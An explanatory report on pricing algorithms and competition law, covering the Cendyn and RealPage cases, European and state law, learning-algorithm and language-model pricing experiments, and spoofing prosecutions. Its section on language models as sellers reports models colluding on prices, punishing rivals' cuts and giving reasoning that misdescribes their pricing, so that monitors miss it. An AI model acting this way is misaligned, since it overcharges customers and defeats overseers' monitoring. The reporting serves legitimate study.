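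In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Bea rejected that argument for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nevada and other western states. He accepted that a licence is an agreement, but said it must also restrain competition in the relevant market, in this case hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. The licences required the hotels to pay for the software but left each hotel free to set its own prices and buy other software. Higher prices did not establish a restraint, because a firm acting alone is allowed to charge more.

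Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but each would still want to win customers from the others. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that rivals may never use the same adviser, but it is less convincing for a program that gives each hotel an actual price, because the research firm leaves pricing to its clients. The American Antitrust Institute objected in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices and make collusion easier.

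The exemption is narrower than that. Bea wrote that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information with their competitors. Hotels that agreed with one another to follow the recommendations would be liable even if the recommendations were not binding. Bea did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. The court declined to reconsider the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025). In April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear it, which does not mean it approved of the decision.

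### What persuaded the Third Circuit

A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the Atlantic City complaint, which she thought was much like the one from Las Vegas. She saw no allegation that Cendyn had pooled the hotels' data. She also noted that the hotels could reject the program's prices and had started using it at different times over fourteen years. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reversed her decision.

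The appeals judges relied most on several paragraphs alleging that the program used rivals' private, real-time information to produce each hotel's price. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how it did this, but the guests could not be expected to explain how secret software worked before seeing any of Cendyn's documents. An exchange of information among competitors can support an inference of agreement because it can make price-fixing easier, though the exchange is not illegal in itself. The court added that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from their sensitive commercial data in such circumstances.

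Pooling alone would not have established the rim, the agreement among the hotels, because a consultant could secretly mix his clients' data without the clients agreeing to anything. The guests therefore alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on its rivals' data and knew that its rivals knew this too. They also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels that uniform adoption would give them access to one another's data and produce significantly higher prices. If the guests can prove it, that sales pitch is the closest parallel in the case to the cinema manager's letter. They also quoted a former Cendyn vice president who had encouraged hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce.

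The judges next considered that a casino-hotel has more reason than an ordinary hotel to fill its rooms, because guests gamble. The guests who sued alleged that the hotels kept following Cendyn's high prices even as occupancy fell, when at least one of them should have cut its rates to draw people into its casino. The court reasoned that keeping prices high made sense only if each hotel was confident that the others would not undercut it, and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation".

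That seems too strong, because figures in one of the court's own footnotes suggest another explanation. Gambling's share of the Atlantic City casinos' revenue fell from about 72% in the state regulator's 2017 report to about 55% in its 2019 report, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. A hotel that earned relatively less from gamblers might have decided on its own to earn more from rooms. But high room rates might equally have caused the change, so the figures do not show that the hotels acted independently. One defendant, Hard Rock, also did not fit the pattern. It opened only in 2018, its rates showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. These are good questions for a later stage, but the guests did not have to answer them in their complaint.

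The 90% acceptance rate mattered less. Bea had read it as a sign that hotels might trust the recommendations or find them convenient, but the Third Circuit thought it supported an inference of agreement when combined with the pooled data and the obstacles to overriding a price. Long-established law prohibits price-fixing agreements even if firms sometimes depart from the agreed prices, so the hotels' right to override was no defence. The court accepted that the claim might have failed if the hotels had routinely ignored the recommendations.

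The hotels adopted the program at different times over fourteen years, but this did not help them, because the guests claimed that the conspiracy was under way by mid-2018, when all the hotels were using the program and prices began to move together, not that it began when the first hotel signed up. The judges added that software which adapts to new data might become capable of supporting collusion long after a hotel has bought it. This is plausible, but if an update made the program collusive in 2018, the hotels agreed to that only if somebody who worked for them learned what had changed and kept using it. The evidence therefore has to cover the whole period of use, just as the majority in *Quoine* asked what the programmer learned at any time before the contract.

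The hotels may still win. Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) notes that the court did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law. The most useful test would be to rerun the program on past dates without the rivals' private data. If the recommended prices barely changed, the pooling allegation would be much weaker. Even if they fell sharply, the guests would still need emails, sales presentations or testimony to prove that hotel managers knew why their prices were so high.

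### Do the two rulings conflict?

Law firms disagree about whether the decisions amount to a split, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take a case. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* describes them as a split, and Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) uses similar language. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, write only that the new ruling "potentially" creates a conflict.

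Holland & Knight (2026) instead sees an emerging consensus. On its reading, a claim that competitors agreed could survive if the claimants allege that the vendor pooled sensitive non-public data to recommend prices, but courts will dismiss it if they cannot. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* notes that the Atlantic City decision was the first by an appeals court to directly address what a complaint alleging a hub-and-spoke algorithmic conspiracy must contain.

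The consensus view is closer to what the judges decided. The Ninth Circuit had no hub-and-spoke claim before it and expressly said that sharing confidential data might change the result, whereas the Third Circuit had both a hub-and-spoke claim and an allegation of pooled data. The clearer disagreement is between the Third Circuit and the two trial judges, who had found similar complaints insufficient. Still, Judge Bea of the Ninth Circuit treated pricing software as a tool for competing, while the Third Circuit's judges began with how it could help firms collude, and future panels may favor either view.

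The two sets of guests also gave different accounts of whether GuestRev used one hotel's private data to price another's rooms. Both accounts could be true only if Cendyn configured it differently in the two cities. The Las Vegas case ended before anyone had to establish how the software worked.

### RealPage and the settlement without an admission

The largest American dispute concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells landlords software for recommending rents. Renters sued RealPage and dozens of landlords, and the cases were combined before Waverly Crenshaw, a federal judge in Tennessee. In December 2023 he let the main claims proceed. He found the strongest support for an agreement in the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that RealPage would demand the same from competing landlords and use all of it to recommend rents. But he chose to apply the rule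 of reason rather than treat the arrangement as illegal *per se*, so claimants who establish an agreement may still have to prove that it harmed competition.

The Justice Department and eight states brought a separate case in North Carolina in August 2024. In November 2025 the Department and RealPage agreed on a settlement in the form of a consent decree, a set of promises that a court can enforce. RealPage agreed to:

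- stop using competitors' non-public data when the software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on non-public data that is at least twelve months old, and not on data from active leases;
- stop using models that measure local effects in areas smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users;
- stop surveying landlords for competitively sensitive information, and stop discussing trends based on non-public data at its meetings with users;
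- accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the Department's case against the landlords.

The decree shows what pricing software enforcers consider acceptable. A vendor may still advise competing landlords and learn from their old private data, but it may not let one landlord's current figures influence another's rent. The decree is not evidence that the landlords agreed to fix rents, because RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

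The landlords have mostly settled as well. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* describes one of the later agreements in the North Carolina case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court in the Tennessee litigation has approved settlements worth almost $360 million. Firms settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of triple damages, so the sum is weak evidence of whether they conspired.

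The attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington can still seek fines and court orders, but Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the private settlements bar their claims on behalf of residents. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge cancelled the March 2027 date for the jury trial in the District of Columbia's case. A verdict on what the landlords understood is therefore still some way off.

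### Europe: silence after a message

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, even if they never reach an agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this idea to a shared computer system in *Eturas* (2016).

Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In August 2009 its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system's internal mail, announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings. The system then applied the cap automatically, though an agency could still give a bigger discount by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and thirty agencies. Some agencies said they had never read the message, and the Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether it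 could presume that they had.

The Court answered in two stages, starting with whether the agencies knew the message's contents. Proof that Eturas sent the message is not enough to show that an agency knew them, because firms accused of a cartel are presumed innocent. A national court may presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports it, as long as the agency has a fair chance to rebut the presumption. It can do so by showing, for instance, that it did not receive the message or did not open that part of the system until some time later. The national court cannot expect the agency to take excessive or unrealistic steps to rebut the presumption.

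If the agency knew about the message, the court may presume that it took part in the plan. The agency can rebut that presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the plan, reported it to the authorities, or behaved inconsistently with it, for example by regularly giving discounts above 3%. Public distancing normally means telling the other participants, but the agencies could not see who else had received the message, so the Court accepted that a clear objection to the administrator might be enough.

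If the agency did not know, it is not a participant merely because the software applied the cap to its bookings. There must be other evidence that it tacitly agreed. The Court thus refused to infer a state of mind from the program's operation alone.

The European approach resembles *Interstate Circuit*, since in both a firm learns of a common plan and goes along with it. The main difference is that silence is stronger evidence against a firm in Europe, where a firm that knows of the plan has to object or act differently. In the United States, the burden of proving that the firm committed to the plan stays with the claimant throughout. A European hotel that accepted 90% of a vendor's prices after reading an invitation to avoid price wars would find it very difficult to show that it had acted independently.

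Under *Eturas*, an agency that never opens its messages may have a defence, which gives a careless firm an advantage over an attentive one. A court could treat deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge, much as American courts do in cases of wilful blindness, but it would need proof that the agency suspected what the messages contained. The case is also easier than many that will follow because the administrator put the plan in writing, whereas a vendor can change how its model weighs competitors' data without telling the firms that use it.

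### Two states change what claimants must prove

California and New York have responded with different kinds of statutes. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's competition law, the Cartwright Act. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence prices. The data can be public or private, so a program that uses only advertised room rates could qualify.

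The statute makes it illegal to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. This adds little, because the conspiracy was already illegal and claimants still have to prove it. A separate provision goes further by prohibiting anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person to adopt its recommendations. A claimant relying on this provision does not have to show that competitors agreed. The statute does not define coercion. A vendor that only offers recommendations should be safe, but one that scores its customers on their overrides, as Cendyn allegedly did, might have to defend the practice.

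AB 325 also changes what a complaint must contain in every Cartwright Act case, including those that do not involve software. The claimant must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but need not allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. This stops judges from applying something like the *Matsushita* test before the claimant has seen any documents. The change may matter less in federal courts, which generally apply their own pleading rules even to state-law claims. It does not change the standard of proof at trial.

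New York's law, section 340-b of the General Business Law, applies only to residential rents. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025), the governor signed it in October 2025 and it took effect on 15 December. It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents on the basis of those recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard. The state therefore has to prove that the software worked this way and that the landlord knew this or ignored the risk, but not that landlords had a common plan. Contracts and product manuals can establish those facts far more easily than they can establish a common plan.

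RealPage sued in November 2025, before the law took effect. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) summarises RealPage's argument that the law violates the First Amendment right to free speech by restricting lawful advice and analysis. New York's attorney general replied that the company was trying to undermine enforcement of competition law, according to May's *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says* (2026).

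On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision against landlords who follow the software's recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she held a recommended rent to be commercial speech even though software generates it. The state must therefore show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its purpose. She thought it would probably fail, but called the decision a "close call". The attorney general has asked her to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged her to stand by the ruling. The rest of the statute remains in force.

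The dispute shows that a pricing-software law is more open to a First Amendment challenge if it doesn't require proof of an agreement. Nobody has a free-speech right to fix prices, so a vendor that carries messages for a cartel cannot rely on the First Amendment. If the state doesn't have to prove a cartel, the vendor can argue that the state is restricting advice it dislikes. California's ban on using an algorithm as part of a conspiracy is less exposed to this argument because it still requires a conspiracy, and its ban on coercion targets pressure more than advice. New York could probably strengthen its position by limiting its ban to recommendations based on competitors' current, non-public data, which is roughly what the RealPage decree restricts.

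Both statutes also depend on a shared program, so they would not normally cover rivals whose separate programs each learn to keep prices high without an agreement or a common vendor.

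## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high on their own

Suppose two online booksellers each buy a program that experiments with prices and keeps using whichever prices earn the most. Neither manager understands how the program works or knows that the other has bought one. Profits dip while the programs experiment, then both sellers' prices rise and stay high. The managers are pleased with the results and leave the programs running. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) uses this example to argue that the booksellers have not broken section 1 of the Sherman Act.

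The sellers exchanged nothing except public prices, and the managers did not foresee what would happen, so the managers had no common understanding. Harrington doubts that any court would find a meeting of minds between two programs either. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. In 2017 the Justice Department also thought liability unlikely for firms that independently adopt similar pricing programs. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) describes a similar gap in European Union law.

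If the managers later found out what their programs were doing, they would be in the same position as the two petrol station owners, who match each other's prices without an agreement.

Economists define collusion without reference to communication. Under Harrington's definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. A high price alone does not meet this definition, so an investigator has to find out how rivals would respond if a firm cut its price.

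### Two programs and a table of scores

Most later research builds on an experiment that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two simulated sellers in a market and gave each a simple learning program of a type called Q-learning. Each seller could choose among fifteen prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations. For each one, the program kept a score for every price it might charge next, 3,375 scores in all. A score estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updated one score:

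new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight given to the next period's profit relative to this period's. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest score. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate.

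To measure the result, the economists used the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means the sellers earn what competitors would, and 1 means they earn as much as if one company owned both. In this market, the product costs 1 to make. With quantities scaled up by a hundred, each seller earns a profit of 22.29 per period when both charge the competitive price of about 1.47, and 33.75 when both charge the monopoly price of about 1.92. Two sellers earning 32.03 each would have a profit gain of (32.03 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or 0.85, which is the average the programs reached in the main setting. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

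The measure does not explain why neither seller undercuts the other. If your rival charges 1.92, you can drop to about 1.66 and make roughly 41 in that period instead of 33.75. One possible reason not to is retaliation, since if your cut sends both sellers back to competitive profits for even one period, you lose 11.46 after gaining about 7. Another is that your program may never have discovered that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion, and shows mathematically how Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting.

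### Forcing a price cut

To tell the two explanations apart, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle, then forced one for a single period to charge the price that would earn the most if its rival did not react. They then let it set its own prices again and watched both programs.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in the next period. Where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival's price fell by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then rose again, in most cases returning to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The seller that had made the forced cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and across the whole experiment the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense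 as punishment but would be odd if prices were simply returning to their earlier level.

The economists also removed the conditions that punishment needs to work. A program with no memory cannot react to a rival's price cut, and without memory the profit gain was small. A program that gives little weight to future profit has little reason to avoid retaliation. When the economists reduced that weight, δ, to 0.35, the profit gain was 0.16, and rounding to the fifteen permitted prices could account for about 0.12 of that.

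This is good evidence that simple programs can learn to punish, but weaker evidence that they do so in real markets. In one typical setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about nineteen months at one price change a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reviews studies in which the collusion disappeared when the programs experimented enough, or broke down when researchers moved trained programs to a different market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

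### Petrol stations in Germany

The main field study comes from Germany, where a transparency rule makes petrol stations' prices public. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on that study, published a shorter account under the same title in 2023.

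The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them around the summer of 2017.

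Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins regardless of the software. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help to pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

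Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain that pattern, because it should also benefit a station with no competitors. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It is much less clear whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The faster response to price cuts may partly result from the method, which used reaction speed as one of the signs that a station had adopted the software.

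It is also unknown whose software the stations used. If every station in a town had bought the same product, the case might be a hub-and-spoke arrangement rather than independent learning. A competition authority could find out by asking the stations, as Clark and Ershov recommend.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each seller's model received its instructions, its production cost, up to a hundred periods of history and the notes it had written to itself, then chose a price.

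The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The first also told the model not to do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. Under the first, profits were close to a monopolist's, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would charge. Under the second, the average profit was 28.62, a profit gain of 0.55. The second prompt's statement that lower prices sell more was not new information, since models given the first prompt gave the same answer when asked. In a later test, the researchers changed the second prompt to say that profit now is better than profit later, which in theory should make retaliation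 less of a deterrent. The profit gain fell only slightly, to 0.52, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often.

This makes the wording of a prompt poor evidence in court of what a manager wanted, since an honest shopkeeper could easily have written the first version. In some cases no person will have written the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which both sellers share an instruction that starts blank and is revised automatically over repeated rounds.

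Fish and colleagues had two kinds of evidence that fear of retaliation kept prices up. When they reset the market to an earlier point and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. They also found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's price from the previous period, which they read as consistent with reward and punishment.

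### High prices that nobody enforces

Later work has weakened the second kind of evidence. A seller that maximizes only its current profit will also lower its price after a rival does, because the rival's cut lowers the seller's own most profitable price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market such a seller lowers its price by 29–44% of the rival's cut. When they told gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to consider only the current period, its prices showed the same statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had found.

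Tran and Yu therefore adapted the forced price cut to language models, which can give different answers to the same question. They copied a running market, forced a cut in one copy, and used the same random draws in both so that, as far as possible, any later difference came from the cut. The table shows some of their results, where a response well above 44% suggests punishment.

| Sellers | Price level (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) | Rival's response, as a share of the forced cut | Did the cut pay? |
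|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 0.73 | 130% | No |
| Small model trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0% | Yes |
| Small model trained against a rival that keeps undercutting | 1.16 | 100% | No |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompts from Fish and colleagues | 0.13 | 23% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompts from Fish and colleagues | 1.23 on average, with wide variation | 101% | Unclear |

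The two small models are the most useful comparison for a court. Tran and Yu trained the same model against two different rivals, then paired each trained version with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and made almost the same profit. The version trained against a price-copying rival learned never to cut its price. It did not learn to respond to cuts, because that rival never cut first, so any newcomer could have safely undercut it. The other version matched cuts in full, so a rival that cut its price by 10% lost money. Their price records would not have revealed this difference. However, the matching appeared in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

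Many of the high prices in other tests were artefacts. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which should not affect a real strategy, the price level changed in six of seven tests of untrained models. Those models were apparently reacting to the size of the numbers. Fish and colleagues had varied the currency unit in their experiments, so this objection applies less to their main result.

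The evidence on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, is mixed. Fish and colleagues ran it 21 times with their first prompt and found an average profit of 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. Tran and Yu found that it matched price cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Tran and Yu's sessions were shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling at period 100. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these results may not hold for current systems.

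Reading what pricing models write is not a reliable substitute for testing how they behave. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' written reasoning with their pricing. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, yet its prices were still above the competitive level. The most collusive model wrote openly that it meant to cooperate but misdescribed what drove its prices. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. However, they measured collusion by profit gain, so their results do not show that any model punished its rivals.

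Most of these experiments also use identical or nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt included a reminder about undercutting earned more.

### Making the test a legal standard

Harrington would ban certain pricing algorithms outright. He argues that courts focus on communication because a human manager's strategy is hidden in his head, so judges cannot tell a punishment from an ordinary response to the market. Investigators could examine a program's strategy by reading its code or, with Q-learning, its table of scores. Where the code is uninformative, as with a neural network, they would have to test the program by varying competitors' prices while holding costs and demand constant and recording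 what it charges.

He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could use section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. Firms could test their programs in advance to learn whether they complied.

The hard part is deciding what to ban. Harrington proposes comparing how often a rule would catch collusive programs with how often it would catch competitive ones. If a rule catches 90% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, but only one program in twenty is collusive, about two-thirds of the programs it catches will be competitive. He is optimistic that the errors can be kept low, because the features that make pricing software efficient, such as estimating demand and reacting quickly to changes, are not the ones that sustain collusion. He says this needs research, and suggests simulating markets to find out which features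 appear only when prices are too high.

Price matching shows why it will be difficult to design a legal test of how pricing programs respond to competitors' price cuts. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price may be competing hard, but its promise also makes undercutting pointless. The test would need a benchmark like Tran and Yu's, so that a program fails only if it responds more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would. Even then, a program that responded strongly only to large or repeated cuts could pass a test that used one small cut. Programs also change as they learn, so the version an investigator tests may differ from the one that was running when prices rose. A duty to keep dated copies would help, but reconstructing the market around them would be harder, because outside a simulation nobody knows exactly how customers would have responded.

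A more basic objection is that punishment may be the wrong thing to look for. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that reasonable algorithms can produce high prices without threats, because a firm that installs an algorithm commits in advance to how it will respond to rivals. Customers would pay too much, but Harrington's ban would not apply.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that sellers collect data on their own pricing, which a regulator could then test statistically. The test measures regret, meaning the extra profit a seller could have made by charging a different price, given what its rivals actually charged. Two sellers who both stay at 1.92 each have a regret of about 7 per period, because either could have made 41 by dropping to 1.66. A program that is good at finding the best price for current conditions will have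 little regret and pass. The test ignores the reason for a high price, so the two small models in the table would both fail.

The regulator also needs to know the seller's costs. In the same market, if a seller whose product costs 1 persuades the regulator that it costs about 1.53, a price of 1.92 will appear to be the seller's best choice. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) makes the audit usable for more kinds of pricing program, but its experiments confirm that a regulator who knows very little about costs may miss prices that are too high. The paper therefore suggests that a rule of reason could be useful.

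An audit based on regret seems suitable if the only consequence is an order to change the program, because customers are overcharged whether or not anyone is enforcing the price. For a fine, a regulator should also have to show that the program punishes price cuts, since otherwise it might be penalising a firm for buying bad software. Neither test shows what the managers knew, but a manager who keeps using the program after receiving a report that it failed can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Section 1 would still not apply, so a legislature or the FTC would first have to prohibit the conduct itself.

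## Trading algorithms: reading purpose from the design of the code

Harrington hopes that competition authorities will one day judge pricing programs by their code. American prosecutors have already used the rules in a trading program to prove its owner's intent in a spoofing case. Spoofing is placing orders that one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders.

Suppose a trader wants to buy corn at $3.00 a bushel while the market price is $3.05. He enters a small order to buy at $3.00, then very large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders and their software see a rush of sellers and lower their prices. Somebody sells him the small amount at $3.00, and he cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them. He can then do the reverse to sell his corn at a higher price.

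Congress made spoofing in the futures markets a crime in 2010. Under the statute, a trader commits it by placing an order that he intends to cancel before it trades. The prosecution has to prove that the trader had this intent when he placed the order, but not that the price moved.

A high cancellation rate proves little, because honest traders cancel most of their orders too. A market-maker offering to sell at $3.06 has to cancel and replace that offer whenever the market moves, perhaps many times a second. In the first criminal spoofing case, the defence put the cancellation rate for high-frequency traders at 98%. Unlike a spoofer, the market-maker is willing to trade at $3.06 for as long as the offer stands.

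### What Coscia asked his programmer to build

Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the anti-spoofing provision, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017). The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

In 2011 Coscia used two programs he had commissioned from a designer, Jeremiah Park. In one round of copper trading, he sold five contracts after placing large buy orders at rising prices. He then entered an order to buy five contracts at a slightly lower price, together with orders to sell 184. The price fell, he bought his five, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times over ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

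Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. The program cancelled them in three situations:

- after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds;
- when another trader filled part of a large order;
- when the small order had filled completely.

Coscia said his orders were real because other traders could accept them while they stood, and sometimes did. He had noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. When regulators asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the small orders carried less risk.

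The third rule makes sense if the large orders were placed only to help fill the small one. Caution might explain the first two rules, but it does not explain why a trader who wanted to sell 184 contracts would stop wanting to after buying five.

Coscia also argued that many lawful orders come with instructions to cancel. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is cancelled unless all of it is filled immediately. The judges replied that a trader who places such an order wants it to trade if the conditions are right, whereas Coscia always meant to cancel. His program's three rules support the judges' view, because it cancelled the large order whether the small order filled, the large order started to fill or nothing happened.

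The trading records showed that the program did what Park had described.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
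| Average size of orders placed, as a share of average size of orders filled | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Coscia also accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange while he was using the software, partly because he placed so many orders. The gap between the cancellation rates of his large and small orders is better evidence. It also addresses the point about the 98%, because a trader who merely cancels a lot should cancel orders of every size at about the same rate. An exchange official testified that he normally saw similar rates across order sizes, and that Coscia was the only trader he had examined in that period whose large and small orders had completely different rates.

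The Seventh Circuit only had to decide whether a rational jury could have convicted, and it relied on the evidence as a whole. But at the hearing, Judge Ripple called Park's testimony critical to proving intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). From the statistics alone, the jury would have had to guess why the large orders almost never traded, whereas Park could testify that Coscia had asked for that outcome.

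### Why the case against Jitesh Thakkar failed

The design of a program is weaker evidence against someone who wrote it for a customer. Jitesh Thakkar's company built trading software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof the market in futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its "back-of-the-book" feature kept Sarao's large orders last in line, so that other orders filled first and he had time to cancel. Sarao paid $24,200 for the software and used it to make over $1 million from spoofed trades, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

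Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing, and Sarao testified against him. Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* reports that he said Thakkar had drafted a contract reflecting Sarao's wish not to have certain orders filled. He said he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to understand what the software was for. But Sarao conceded that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders and whether to use the back-of-the-book feature.

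The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy midway through the trial because there was no evidence that the two men had agreed to spoof. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other counts, and ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal. The government then dropped the case, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) describes.

The feature was good evidence of what Sarao wanted, because he had ordered it and then used it to spoof. To convict Thakkar, the jury also had to be sure he knew how his customer would use it. The contract and his expertise suggested that he did, but neither showed it as clearly as a request for a decoy. Park, who had heard that request, would have found it much harder to raise doubt about what he knew.

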